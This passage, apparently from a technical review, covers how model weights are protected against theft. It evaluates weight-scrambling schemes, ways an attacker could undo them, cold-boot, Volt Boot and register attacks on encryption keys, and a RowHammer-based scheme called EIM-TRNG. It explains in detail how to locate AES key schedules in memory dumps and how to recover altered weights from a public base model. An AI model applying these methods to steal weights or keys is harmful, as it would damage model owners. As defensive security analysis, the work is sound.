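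*SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by correcting the results of the multiplications instead of writing the real weights back. It protects spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Gradients work poorly in these networks, so *SNNGX* chooses a small set of sign bits to flip using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate solutions. The table compares these choices with random ones.

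| Dataset | Accuracy before | Chosen bits flipped | Accuracy after | Random bits needed for about the same drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST (digits) | 98.1% | 37 | 19.7% | 820,000 |
| DVSGesture (hand gestures) | 91.7% | 17 | 9.1% | 1.7 million |
| EEGMMIDB (brain signals) | 86.2% | 77 | 48.9% | 1.7 million |
| Braille Letter (touch) | 99.0% | 10 | 26.4% | 70,000 |
| SHD (speech) | 65.6% | 230 | 19.6% | 200,000 |

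The brain-signal task has only two classes, so 48.9 per cent is no better than guessing.

### Can the attacker find the altered weights?

Both schemes leave more than 99.8 per cent of the weights unchanged in memory, so they protect the model only if the attacker cannot tell which weights are wrong or cannot work around them.

Wong and colleagues estimated how long trial and error would take. Their weakest case is a DVSGesture layer of 1,152 weights with 17 flipped signs. There are about 3 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 17 positions out of 1,152, roughly as many as there are 124-bit keys. But the attacker doesn't need all 17. Undoing the right five brings accuracy back to about 40 per cent, and the number of ways to choose five is only

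1,152! / (5! × 1,147!) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

Wong and colleagues estimate that one RTX 4090 graphics card can run 6,900 trials per second. At that rate, the search would take about 77 years. The paper gives 27 years, which doesn't follow from its own inputs. A thousand cards would need about a month. For eight flips, the paper's estimate rises to 270 million years. Wong and colleagues recommend altering at least 30 weights in any layer.

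That's sensible advice against trial and error, but undoing only some of the flips produces a partly working model, so the attacker can tell when they're getting closer. A partly correct AES key gives no such clue, because decrypting with it produces nonsense. According to Wong and colleagues, no single flip matters much on its own, which makes the search for flips slower but doesn't rule it out.

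A cleverer attacker would look for weights that stand out. Cai and colleagues found that altering ResNet-18's weights by 0.1 kept them within the model's normal range, while altering them by 0.5 made many of them obvious outliers. They also recomputed the gradients on the altered model to see whether the same weights still ranked highest. On average, the 1,000 highest-ranked weights in each layer included 14.3 per cent of the altered weights in ResNet-101 and 40.8 per cent in VGG-16. Cai and colleagues consider this safe because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 weights out of 1,000, but that again assumes the attacker needs all 20.

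Their results also show that a copy can be useless for its original task and still help with an attack. The altered VGG-16 was right less than 1 per cent of the time, but misleading images designed on it cut the real model's accuracy from 71.59 to 37.59 per cent. Images designed on the real weights cut it to 11.66 per cent, so the altered copy's images caused more than half as large a drop.

A public base model makes the altered weights far easier to find. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.0310 to 0.0312, and the owner then adds 0.1 and stores 0.1312. If the layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, this value looks normal. But the attacker can subtract the base model and see that this weight differs by 0.1002, while the others in the layer differ by perhaps a few ten-thousandths. The attacker can then put back the base value of 0.0310, which is only 0.0002 away from the fine-tuned weight.

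These numbers are invented, but the method should work whenever the owner's alterations are much larger than the changes from fine-tuning. Smaller alterations would be harder to spot, but the owner would need many more of them to ruin the model. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues consider an attacker who has a base model. If the model was trained from scratch and no related model is public, the attacker would have to rely on outliers, gradients or retraining instead.

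### Retraining as a test of protection

An attacker can retrain the altered copy on whatever data they have, without first finding the alterations. Cai and colleagues didn't test this. Wong and colleagues assume it can't happen because data protection law and trade secrecy keep the training data private, but data protection law may not deter an attacker who is already willing to steal a model.

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to choose which parts of a network to alter. Changing 275 of the 11 million weights in ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07 to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Altering 275 weights at random positions left it at about 91 per cent.

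For VGG-11, an attacker with 10 per cent of the training data could retrain the altered model to raise its accuracy from 10.78 to 48.75 per cent, compared with 92.39 per cent for the original. Spreading the changes over many layers limited this recovery. When the researchers put the same number of changes into the first layer only, accuracy fell just as far, but retraining largely restored it.

The result did not carry over to a larger model. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, applied NNSplitter to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, and scored how well the images matched their descriptions. NNSplitter lowered the score from 0.267 to 0.187, but one pass of training on 100 samples raised it to 0.240, and training on 1,000 samples restored it to 0.267.

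LoREnc, the scheme Ahn and colleagues propose, removes the strongest patterns from every weight matrix instead of altering a few individual weights, and it resisted recovery better. The score fell to 0.118 and recovered to only 0.159 with 1,000 samples. With 100,000 samples it reached 0.231, regaining about three-quarters of what it had lost. Ahn and colleagues describe this as preventing meaningful recovery, which seems overstated.

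In other schemes, the accuracy an attacker can recover also depends on how much data they have. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) reports that an attacker with the wrong key and 100 images could retrain a CIFAR-10 model to only 12.69 per cent accuracy. With 1,000 images they reached 46.73 per cent, and with 10,000, 86.31 per cent. *Deep-Lock* (2020) cites a figure of 78.53 per cent for a rival scheme, HPNN, when the attacker has a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data.

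Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well the attacker could have done with the same data and no stolen weights. If 10,000 images are enough to train a good model from scratch, 86 per cent doesn't prove that the protection failed. And if training from scratch would have reached only 30 per cent, an attacker who reached 48.75 per cent still gained from the theft. Zhou, Luo and colleagues compare the retrained copy with the original, but not with a fresh network trained on the same data. Won and colleagues did make that comparison and found that even badly damaged weights could give the attacker a large head start.

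A reasonable standard is that the theft fails if the stolen copy gives the attacker no useful head start over what they could get legally. If the stolen model was built on a public base model, the comparison should start from that base model, since the attacker can download it for free.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) comes close to this test with BERT, an early language model. The owner locks the model so that it works badly on hardware that skips some of the weights. Retraining the locked versions gave about the same results as fine-tuning a similarly thinned-out BERT from scratch, which suggests the stolen weights helped the attacker little. For image classifiers, retraining restored most of the accuracy within about five passes through the data at one of three lock settings, but at the other two the models stayed below the accuracy of an unlocked one.

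### Evidence from newer language models

Changing a few weights can wreck a large language model too. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few weights to zero in each of five models. Earlier researchers had identified these "super weights" by the unusually large activations they cause. Zeroing them in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so a model that can no longer write may still be fairly good at picking answers.

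Keeping only these weights on the chip and leaving everything else in DRAM would probably not stop the theft, because they are already in the pretrained model. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions caused the largest activations for all 1,000 sample texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Anyone with the public base model can find those positions and copy the values, which fine-tuning has probably changed very little.

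Subramanian and colleagues also found that training only the super weights, with everything else frozen, reduced OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B to chance accuracy, while small coordinated changes across whole layers improved them. These models were undamaged, but the result suggests that an attacker trying to repair an altered model should retrain whole layers rather than only the weights that look suspicious. A defence tested only against retraining of the suspicious weights could look stronger than it is.

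Few studies have directly tested retraining on altered language models. Ahn and colleagues report that LoREnc raised the perplexity of Llama 3 by 8,793 and made GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly, but the retraining results in their main text are all for Stable Diffusion. The usual limits on the attacker's data may also need rethinking for language models, because one per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, while one per cent of a language model's pretraining text can be tens of billions of words, much of it public.

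An attacker who has the base model may not need any data. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents an attack on ArrowCloak, a scheme that disguises fine-tuned weights before they leave a TEE. The attack reconstructs the weights from the disguised version, the public base model and a description of the architecture, without querying the victim model or training on any examples.

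## When can an attacker find a key that is kept in a buffer?

A buffer is any place where a computer holds data temporarily. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues object to keeping a key in a buffer, but a buffer can be in DRAM or inside the processor.

| Where the key is | Can someone who reads all of DRAM find it? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary variable or staging area in DRAM | Yes |
| An expanded cipher key in DRAM | Yes, even if many of its bits are wrong |
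| A queue of random numbers awaiting use | Yes, if the queue is in DRAM |
| Processor registers | Only if something copies them to DRAM, which operating systems often do |
| A processor cache | Often, because caches write changed data back to DRAM |
| Other on-chip SRAM, or fuses | Only if software copies the key out |

### Keys in ordinary memory

A program that decrypts a file usually holds the key in a variable, which takes up a few bytes of DRAM. Nothing labels those bytes as a key, so the attacker has to search for them. Halderman and colleagues describe a simple search that tries every sequence of bytes as the key and checks whether it decrypts some known data correctly. If a 128-bit key starts at a multiple of four bytes, 1 GB of memory contains at most 2²⁸ candidates, or about 268 million. A GPU with 48 GB of memory contains at most about 13 billion. At ten million candidates a second,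 a program could test all 13 billion in a little over 20 minutes.

If the key encrypts weights, the attacker doesn't need to know any of the data in advance. In bfloat16, the top exponent bit is 1 only for numbers with magnitude 2 or more, and nearly all weights are smaller. Decrypting with a wrong key produces random bits, so this bit is 0 only half the time. The chance that a wrong key gives 0 for all of 80 weights is one in 2⁸⁰, and there are only about 2³⁴ (13 billion) candidates. So 160 bytes of encrypted weights should be enough to identify the right key.

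This search fails if even one bit of the copied key is wrong, but someone who reads the memory of a running machine normally gets a perfect copy.

Software can overwrite a key after using it, as Halderman and colleagues recommend, but this protects the key only from snapshots taken after the overwrite. A server that keeps decrypting data needs its key all the time, so it can't overwrite it.

Random numbers can also be stored in a buffer before they become keys. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues mention DR-STRaNGe, a DRAM-based random number generator that uses buffering to hide delays, but they don't say where the buffer is. If it were in DRAM, an attacker could copy the numbers before any program used them, and would then have a short list of likely keys, however random the numbers were. The attacker couldn't read a queue inside an on-chip memory controller.

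### Finding an expanded AES key

AES encrypts data in rounds, each with its own round key. It derives the round keys from the original key, and together they form the key schedule. For a 128-bit key, the schedule has 11 round keys of 16 bytes each (176 bytes in total), and the first is the original key. Programs usually calculate the schedule once and leave it in memory to save time. Every disk-encryption system that Halderman and colleagues studied did this.

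The schedule is much easier to recognise than a bare key because most of it is redundant. It divides into 44 words of 4 bytes, w₀ to w₄₃. The first four are the key, and most of the others follow the rule

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₄ ⊕ wᵢ₋₁,

where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For every fourth word, AES first scrambles wᵢ₋₁ in a fixed way. Forty of the 44 words therefore follow from earlier ones. A random block of 176 bytes would fit all 40 rules with a probability of one in 2¹²⁸⁰.

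Halderman and colleagues wrote a program that treats the block starting at each byte of memory as a possible key schedule. It counts the bits that break the schedule's rules and reports the block if there are few enough, so it tolerates errors. It doesn't need any encrypted data to test the key. The researchers also recovered parts of schedules after another program had reused some of the memory.

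An attacker can also use the key schedule to repair a damaged key. Suppose a 256-bit key is stored without its schedule and a tenth of its ones have faded to zeros. About 12 bits are then wrong, and the attacker has more than 2⁵⁶ possible originals to choose from. With the schedule, the attacker can work on small pieces of the key separately. For a 128-bit key, certain groups of seven bytes in the first two round keys depend on only four bytes of the original key. The attacker's program ranks the possible values of each group by how likely they are to have faded into the bytes in the memory image. It then combines the most likely values into whole keys and checks each key against the full schedule.

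Halderman and colleagues' algorithm reconstructed a 128-bit AES key in a fraction of a second when 15 per cent of the bits in its key schedule had decayed towards their ground state and 0.1 per cent had flipped the other way. At 30 per cent decay, it recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds. They outline how to extend the method to 256-bit keys. They also repaired RSA private keys, though only with less decay. Repairing a 2,048-bit key took a median of 4.5 seconds at 4 per cent decay and 2.5 minutes at 6 per cent.

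Attackers will rarely need to tolerate that many errors. In the tests on FileVault, TrueCrypt and dm-crypt (Linux's built-in disk encryption), the recovered AES keys had no wrong bits. The attack on BitLocker, from cutting the power to browsing the decrypted disk, took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

Loop-AES, another disk-encryption program, made keys easier to find with a measure meant to protect them. To stop the key from leaving a permanent imprint on the memory cells, it kept a second copy of each schedule with every bit inverted and regularly swapped the two. Few other programs store schedules in such pairs, so the inverted copies helped the attacker identify the keys and provided extra data for correcting errors.

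Halderman and colleagues suggest a better way to store a key K that isn't in use. The program fills a large buffer with random data R and stores K ⊕ H(R), where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that changes completely if one input bit changes. If even a few bits of R fade during a cold-boot attack, the attacker can't calculate H(R) without an enormous search. But an adversary with a perfect copy of DRAM can read R, calculate H(R) and recover K.

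### Keys in processor registers

If no part of DRAM is safe for a key, the owner can try to keep it in the processor. *TRESOR Runs Encryption Securely Outside RAM* (Müller, Freiling and Dewald, 2011) presents a modified Linux kernel that does this for disk encryption. TRESOR stores the AES key in four debug registers, which programmers normally use to pause a program at a chosen point. On a 64-bit processor, these registers hold 4 × 64 = 256 bits, exactly enough for the longest AES key, and only the kernel can read them.

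A key in an ordinary register soon ends up in DRAM, because the operating system saves a program's registers there whenever it switches the processor to another program. TRESOR therefore prevents switching while it encrypts a block of data, and it clears its working registers before it allows switching again. It also can't leave a key schedule in DRAM, so it recalculates the schedule for every 16-byte block. It still ran slightly faster than Linux's standard version of AES because it used Intel's built-in AES instructions.

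To test TRESOR, Müller and colleagues ran it in a virtual machine and copied the machine's memory from outside. A key-finding tool by two of Halderman's co-authors found the standard version's key but not TRESOR's. That proved little, because the tool looks for key schedules and TRESOR doesn't store any. So they also searched for pieces of the known key. They found no match longer than three bytes, and matches that short would be expected by chance. The result was the same while the system was moving data from memory to disk and after it had been suspended. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out some rare piece of kernel code that copies the debug registers to DRAM.

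TRESOR's key passes through DRAM at startup. The user types a password, and TRESOR derives the key from it in ordinary memory, copies the key into the registers and overwrites what remains in memory. An attacker who took a snapshot later wouldn't find the key, but one who began recording DRAM at startup could. Virtual machines are a bigger problem, because the host keeps a simulated copy of their registers in its own main memory. Müller and colleagues consider TRESOR insecure on virtual machines, so a company that rents a virtual server for its model couldn't rely on it.

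Registers have room for very few keys, but one can be enough to protect the others. *Security Through Amnesia* (Simmons, 2011) describes Loop-Amnesia, which keeps one key in registers and uses it to mask any number of other keys in DRAM. An attacker who reads DRAM would find only the masked keys.

Blass and Robertson (2012), in *TRESOR-HUNT*, showed how to get a key out of the registers. They used FireWire, a type of port that gave attached devices direct read and write access to the first 4 GB of memory. They placed a short piece of code in the kernel's memory, the processor ran it, and the code copied the debug registers into DRAM, where they could read the key. They tried this ten times on a PC with TRESOR. Copying the memory took several minutes, and the other steps took almost no time.

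An adversary who only reads DRAM couldn't do this. They also couldn't load a kernel module that reads the registers, an attack that Müller and colleagues describe and that requires root access. TRESOR blocks that attack if the owner builds the kernel without support for loadable modules.

Blass and Robertson recommend an IOMMU to restrict which memory a device can reach, and argue that it would make register-only encryption unnecessary. That seems wrong for cold-boot attacks, because an IOMMU can't protect memory chips that an attacker has moved to another computer. Register-only encryption still helps in that case because it keeps the key off those chips.

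### Keys in on-chip SRAM and fuses

On-chip SRAM can hold much more than registers can. Some of it is scratch memory with its own addresses, but most is usually cache. When a processor needs cache space, it writes changed data back to DRAM, so a key that a program handles in the normal way can end up in DRAM as well as in the cache. Some research designs for ARM processors lock part of the cache to prevent this. Müller and colleagues doubted that locking could work well on x86 processors, which give programmers little control over the cache.

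SRAM also resists the usual cold-boot attack. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) cooled a Raspberry Pi 4 to −40 °C and cut its power for a few milliseconds. About half of the bits in its data caches came back wrong, the error rate expected if no data had survived. Halderman's repair method would also be hard to apply, because an SRAM cell that loses power can come back as either value, while DRAM cells mostly fade in a known direction.

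Mahmod and Hicks then recovered the data with a method they call Volt Boot. Modern chips have separate power supplies for different parts, so the researchers used an outside source to power the part containing the target memory while the rest of the device lost power. They then restarted the device with their own software and read the memory.

On two Raspberry Pi models, the researchers recovered the first-level caches and the vector registers (large registers for calculating on several numbers at once) without errors. With Linux running on a Raspberry Pi 4, they recovered all of a 4 KB test array, but only 86 to 92 per cent of one as large as the cache, because other programs had displaced some of it. On a third device, they read 128 KB of scratch memory with an error rate of 2.7 per cent, mostly where the startup code had overwritten it. They couldn't recover the Raspberry Pis' second-level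 caches, which the video processor overwrites at startup.

A 32-byte key would have a good chance of surviving in any of the memories that Volt Boot can reach. However, Mahmod and Hicks tested vector registers on ARM chips, not the x86 debug registers that TRESOR uses. When Müller and colleagues restarted seven real x86 machines, the debug registers were zero every time. Nobody seems to have tried Volt Boot on a data-centre GPU.

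Volt Boot requires more than the ability to read DRAM. The attacker needs access to the circuit board and has to start the device with their own software. A chip that clears its SRAM at startup, or runs only software signed by the manufacturer, would resist it. But an attacker who reads all of DRAM with a cold-boot attack already has physical access to the machine, and could try Volt Boot too. The owner of a phone or a camera should probably plan for both attacks. An attacker who reads a server's memory through a software flaw can't use Volt Boot.

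Mahmod and Hicks later described a slower attack in *UnTrustZone*. SRAM cells age slightly differently depending on the data they hold, and the researchers sped up this ageing until the data left an imprint. They then read the imprint from the cells' power-on values. The secrets they recovered included an AES key protected by TrustZone, ARM's hardware isolation, which their earlier paper had listed as a defence against Volt Boot. This attack also requires far more than a copy of DRAM.

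Fuses are not part of DRAM, so whether an attacker can find a key stored in them depends on how the key gets to the circuit that uses it. If wiring on the chip carries it directly to an encryption circuit, the key never enters DRAM. A memory-encryption engine that keeps its key inside the processor also keeps it out of DRAM. But if software reads the fuses into a variable, the key is as exposed as any other variable.

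### Two products that encrypt weights

Even a perfectly hidden key doesn't protect the weights if the processor writes them to DRAM after decrypting them. TRESOR has the same limit, since it protects the disk encryption key but not the files that programs have opened.

In the documentation for OpenVINO, its toolkit for running neural networks, Intel tells developers to decrypt the model into a temporary memory buffer with separate software, such as OpenSSL, and load it from there. The sample code keeps the password in an ordinary variable. An attacker who copies DRAM while the decrypted model is in the buffer gets the password but doesn't need it, because the copy also contains the decrypted weights.

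OpenVINO's documentation suggests using Intel SGX, a type of TEE, to protect the decryption secrets. That could hide the password, but the weights would stay exposed unless the model also ran inside the TEE. According to OpenVINO's blog, this kind of encryption protects a model only on disk. Won and colleagues, who copied a decrypted OpenVINO model out of a Raspberry Pi, reported the problem to Intel in March 2021. Intel recommended secure enclaves, which cheap devices don't always have.

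STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* describes an accelerator for small devices that fetches encrypted weights from external memory and decrypts them on the way in, with a delay of only three or four clock cycles. The 128-bit keys are in the accelerator's connections to the rest of the chip. According to STMicroelectronics, decrypted data never leaves the accelerator unencrypted. In normal operation, someone who reads all the external memory would get neither the keys nor the unencrypted weights.

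Layers that the accelerator can't run are an exception. The device's main processor runs these in software, but it can't decrypt the weights, so the accelerator writes them unencrypted into a temporary memory area. An attacker who can read external memory can see these weights if the developer has put that area there. The accelerator also doesn't encrypt activations automatically, so any in external memory could help an attacker work out the weights.

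The application sets the keys each time it starts the accelerator, and STMicroelectronics leaves the developer to supply and manage them. A key written into program code in external memory would be easy to find. The sample project's key is AABBCCDD repeated four times, which is fine for a test but would be a poor choice for a product.

STMicroelectronics also advises developers to keep the cipher's other settings as secret as possible, although its current software fixes every setting except the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should be secure even if everything except the key is public, so this secrecy shouldn't be necessary. The document lists the cipher's settings but doesn't explain how the cipher works, so outsiders can't easily judge its strength.

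### Which part of the claim holds?

An adversary who can read all of DRAM will find a key kept in a buffer there, probably within minutes, and an expanded AES key is the easiest to find. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues are right about these buffers, but their claim doesn't hold for a key that stays in protected registers, on-chip SRAM or fuses. All the published attacks described above on keys in those places require some capability besides reading DRAM, such as writing to memory, running code in the kernel or handling the chip.

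EIM-TRNG itself relies on such a buffer. In the last step of its procedure, the memory controller copies a 256-bit secret into an on-chip SRAM buffer. The paper's comparison table lists the scheme as having no buffer or key, but elsewhere the paper calls the same 256 bits a key and a password. An adversary who could read that SRAM would learn the secret. If the adversary can't read it, the owner could keep an ordinary 256-bit AES key in the same 32 bytes.

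An AES key could even be safer than EIM-TRNG's secret, because the chip can generate the key internally and never write it to DRAM. EIM-TRNG reads its secret from a DRAM row, and the published procedure has no step for erasing those bits afterwards.

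## How does EIM-TRNG put randomness into stored weights?

EIM-TRNG uses RowHammer, normally an attack, to scramble the owner's data. The memory controller hammers the DRAM rows beside a page of weights until some of the page's bits flip, and leaves the altered page in memory. The name is short for "encoding-in-memory true random number generator". A true random number generator (TRNG) takes its bits from a physical process such as electrical noise, whereas a pseudo-random generator calculates them from a starting value, so anyone who learns that value can repeat the calculation.

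Zhou, Almalky and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 3 July 2025. By August 2025 they had not revised it or listed a journal or conference. No new version, reply or independent test seems to have appeared since.

### Hammering a page of weights

A circuit called a sense amplifier reads a DRAM cell by detecting whether the cell's charge is above or below a halfway level, and outputs a 1 or a 0. Hammering makes vulnerable cells leak towards that level. Zhou, Almalky and colleagues report that some cells leak so easily that they flip every time, and call these flips fixed. Other cells end up near the halfway level, where thermal noise determines the outcome, so the same cell may flip in one trial and not in the next. The sense amplifier then writes its result back at full charge, and the random outcome becomes an ordinary stored bit.

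The procedure has five steps:

1. A program loads a page of unencrypted weights into a DRAM row, which becomes the victim row.
2. The memory controller writes data to the rows on either side and then opens and closes them many times.
3. The victim row now contains unchanged bits, fixed flips and unpredictable flips. The system uses this "encryption row" in place of the original. It repeats the hammering to find out which cells are unpredictable.
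4. The controller selects a continuous stretch of 256 bits in the encryption row, based on how many unpredictable flips it contains and how they are spread.
5. It copies those 256 bits to SRAM on the chip.

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues also propose shuffling the original pages with the altered ones, so that an attacker can't tell which belong together. Taken literally, this would leave the original pages elsewhere in DRAM. The paper doesn't say whether the system deletes them.

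The third step is also ambiguous. In the text, the hammered row itself becomes the encryption row, but in the caption to the overview diagram, the controller writes the weights to the encryption row "according to" the flipped page, as if the encryption row and the flipped page were different rows.

### How does the owner get the weights back?

The paper gives two algorithms, both for measuring which cells flip. It gives none for decoding, which ought to be simple. Let W be the original page and F a page of the same size that has a 1 wherever a bit flipped and a 0 everywhere else. The altered page is then

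W′ = W ⊕ F,

and the owner recovers the original by applying the same flips again:

W = W′ ⊕ F.

To do this, the owner needs F or a list of the positions that flipped. The paper gives three different accounts of what the owner keeps. In the introduction, the key is the locations of the flips. In the procedure, it is the 256-bit segment. In the experiments, the SRAM stores 50 to 80 random numbers for swapping pages.

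The 256-bit segment can't be enough by itself. An 8 KB row holds 65,536 bits, so the segment covers 1/256 of the row and contains no information about flips elsewhere. Even for the bits it covers, the segment shows their values after hammering but not which of them changed.

A list of positions would work, but it could be longer than 256 bits. Each position in the row takes 16 bits, so 256 bits can hold 16 positions. In the older memory that Kim, Daly and colleagues tested, up to one cell in 1,700 was susceptible, or nearly 40 per row. The list would also have to include the fixed flips, because they damage the weights too.

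If the owner leaves the fixed flips off the list, they may not be able to find them again by hammering the same row later. A cell's chance of flipping depends on the data around it, as Hu, Fei and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Memory Cells Vulnerability for DRAM Security*. To repeat the measurement reliably, the owner might have to fill the row with the original weights, which are what they are trying to recover.

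### How unpredictable are the flips?

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues measured bit flips in Samsung DDR4 memory. They controlled the temperature and attached the memory to an FPGA board, a programmable circuit board that can send commands directly to it. They switched off refresh and error correction so that neither would hide flips.

In each trial of the first experiment, the researchers wrote data to the victim row and its two neighbours, opened the neighbours alternately, one million times each, and then checked the victim row for changes. They ran ten sets of 1,000 trials and kept only the cells that were unpredictable in every set, meaning that they flipped at least once but fewer than 1,000 times in each. The cells they plotted had flip probabilities ranging from under 0.1 to nearly 1, with many between 0.2 and 0.8.

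The second experiment varied the number of activations in steps of 1,000. Of the ten cells plotted, four soon flipped in almost every trial, two flipped more often as the hammering increased but still far from every time, and one hardly flipped at all. Two others sometimes flipped less often after more hammering. The amount of hammering therefore affects which cells are useful, since a cell that flips unpredictably at one setting may flip every time at another. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of RowHammer attacks that plant backdoors in neural networks, describes a similar effect, in which flips were sporadic at first but became reproducible after 200 to 500 refresh cycles of sustained hammering.

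*Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) provides independent evidence that RowHammer is partly random. It reports that the number of activations needed to cause a row's first flip changes unpredictably over time. But much of the pattern of flips is stable. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (2019) used the flips as a device fingerprint, which works only if they are largely repeatable. *FP-Rowhammer* (2023), another fingerprinting study, found that individual flips were not deterministic, but that every 2 MB chunk of memory had its own recognisable set.

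In the EIM-TRNG experiments, the outcome in an unpredictable cell changes from trial to trial, but the cell's location stays the same because the researchers selected cells that were unpredictable in all ten sets. A key made from the outcomes would therefore be new each time, while one made from the locations would be much the same for a given row, data pattern and amount of hammering.

### How much entropy is in 256 bits?

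A cell that flips in half of trials provides one bit of min-entropy, and a cell that flips in 20 or 80 per cent of trials provides about 0.32 bits. A cell that flips once in 1,000 trials also meets the paper's definition of unpredictable, but provides only 0.0014 bits. An attacker who guesses "no flip" for such a cell will nearly always be right, so Zhou, Almalky and colleagues are wrong to describe cells with low flip probabilities as particularly valuable for security.

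Kim, Patel and colleagues (2018) chose cells more strictly for *D-RaNGe*, which generates random bits by reading DRAM cells too early. They read every cell 1,000 times and divided the results into groups of three bits. They kept a cell only if all eight possible groups appeared equally often, to within 10 per cent. The worst cell they kept had a Shannon entropy of 0.95 bits per reading.

The 256-bit segment probably contains few unpredictable cells. *FP-Rowhammer* found an average of 711 flips in each 2 MB chunk, or one in about 23,600 bits. At that density, only about one 256-bit segment in 90 would contain a flip. Even if one cell in 1,700 were susceptible, only about one segment in seven would contain such a cell. Switching off refresh should produce more flips, and the controller can look for the best segment, but it is very unlikely to find one with 256 cells that all behave like fair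 coins. If the best segment had ten such cells, hammering would contribute ten bits of entropy, which allows only 1,024 possibilities. The other 246 bits would be weight data, possibly including some bits that flip every time.

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues don't say how many unpredictable cells their rows had. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe building a key from the unpredictable cells alone. Such a key would be much stronger, but the controller would have to collect bits from scattered places, probably across several rows.

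The paper also omits the usual checks on a random number generator. It lists randomness quality among the things it rigorously evaluates, but it contains no estimate of total entropy, no test of whether neighbouring cells flip independently, and no results from the NIST test suite. That suite is a set of 15 statistical tests, published by the US standards agency, that look for patterns such as too many ones or suspiciously long runs. An insecure generator can still pass them, but a failure is a clear warning.

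### Would it work in an ordinary computer?

According to the paper, EIM-TRNG needs no hardware modification and would be easy to deploy on ordinary DRAM chips. The memory chips in the experiments were indeed unmodified, but the conditions were not those of a normal computer. Opening two rows a million times each, at about 50 nanoseconds per opening, takes

2 × 10⁶ × 50 ns = 100 milliseconds.

DDR4 memory normally refreshes every row within 64 milliseconds, so a refresh would interrupt the hammering. The owner would have to suspend refresh, which puts other data at risk, or use fewer activations and probably get fewer flips. All 10,000 trials would take about 17 minutes per victim row.

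The scheme also depends on a fault that manufacturers are trying to remove. If hammering the HBM of a data-centre GPU produces no flips, as Lin and colleagues found, the scheme can't currently protect weights stored there.

### The tests on two neural networks

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues tested the protection on ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, two small image classifiers, using CIFAR-10. They swapped "secret rows" with original rows until accuracy fell close to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. This took 50 swaps for ResNet-20 and 80 for ResNet-56.

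The paper describes these as swaps between page-table entries, so the damage seems to come mainly from putting pages in the wrong places. It doesn't report how much the RowHammer flips alone would reduce accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shuffling than for the RowHammer randomness.

Fifty swaps is a lot for ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights. The paper doesn't give the number format or the page size. If each weight takes 32 bits and pages are 4 KB, the model fills around 264 pages, and 50 separate swaps of two pages would move 100 of them, well over a third. At 8 bits per weight, the whole model would fit in about 66 pages.

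The paper also doesn't explain how the owner would remember the swaps. Identifying one of 264 pages takes 9 bits, so a list of 50 pairs takes 900 bits, more than the 256-bit secret can hold. An on-chip pseudo-random generator could produce the list from a 256-bit key, but the paper doesn't describe one.

The second test simulated a thief who has the altered model and 1 per cent of the training data, or 500 images. Retraining the altered model gave the same accuracy as training a network from random weights. This suggests that the altered weights were no more useful to this thief than random ones. But the paper doesn't report the accuracies, and with so few images both networks may have learned very little.

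Zhou, Almalky and colleagues considered only one attack, retraining. They didn't try to put the swapped pages back in order, look for implausible weights, or compare the altered model with a public base model, and they didn't consider an attacker who has measured the memory chip. Hu and colleagues built an electrical model of DRAM cells and measured its parameters on seven DDR4 modules, using the same type of FPGA board. They warn that attackers who know how easily individual cells flip may use this to predict what those cells contain, including when the flips are used to generate secret keys. Such an attacker needs more than a copy of DRAM, but could narrow down which bits of a hammered page are likely to be wrong.

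### Other ways to get random numbers from DRAM

Zhou, Almalky and colleagues compare EIM-TRNG with other designs that use DRAM to produce random numbers. The other designs supply random bits to any program that requests them, perhaps for use as an encryption key, but none of them protects weights.

*D-RaNGe* shortens the delay between opening a DRAM row and reading from it. The standard delay for the memory in the study is 18 nanoseconds. At 6 to 13 nanoseconds, some cells give a 1 or a 0 at random, because the sense amplifier hasn't finished amplifying the cell's signal. Kim, Patel and colleagues found suitable cells in chips from all three major manufacturers, though never more than four in a 64-byte block. The cells' output passed all 15 NIST tests for randomness.

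*QUAC-TRNG* (Olgun, Patel and colleagues, 2021) opens four rows almost at once by sending commands faster than the memory's specification allows. If the rows contain conflicting data, their charges nearly cancel out, and noise partly determines what the sense amplifiers read. The raw bits are biased, so the generator collects blocks with an estimated 256 bits of entropy and condenses each block into 256 output bits with SHA-256, a standard hash function. These blocks have to be much longer than 256 bits. When Olgun and colleagues tested the too-early reads used in *D-RaNGe*, even the best 512-bit block in each memory module had only about 47 bits of entropy on average, so they needed six reads for one 256-bit number. EIM-TRNG instead copies 256 raw bits and uses them directly.

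In *FracDRAM* (Gao, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2022), the controller interrupts normal operations to leave cells at about half charge, so that noise affects how the sense amplifiers read them. The table gives the EIM-TRNG paper's performance figures.

| Design | Source of randomness | Delay (microseconds) | Speed (Mb/s) | Energy (picojoules per bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIM-TRNG | Unpredictable RowHammer flips | Over 1,500 | 0.1–1 | Over 120,000 |
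| QUAC-TRNG | Four rows opened together | 1.94 | 3,440 | About 1.5 |
| D-RaNGe | Cells read too early | 1.5 | 7,480 | About 2 |
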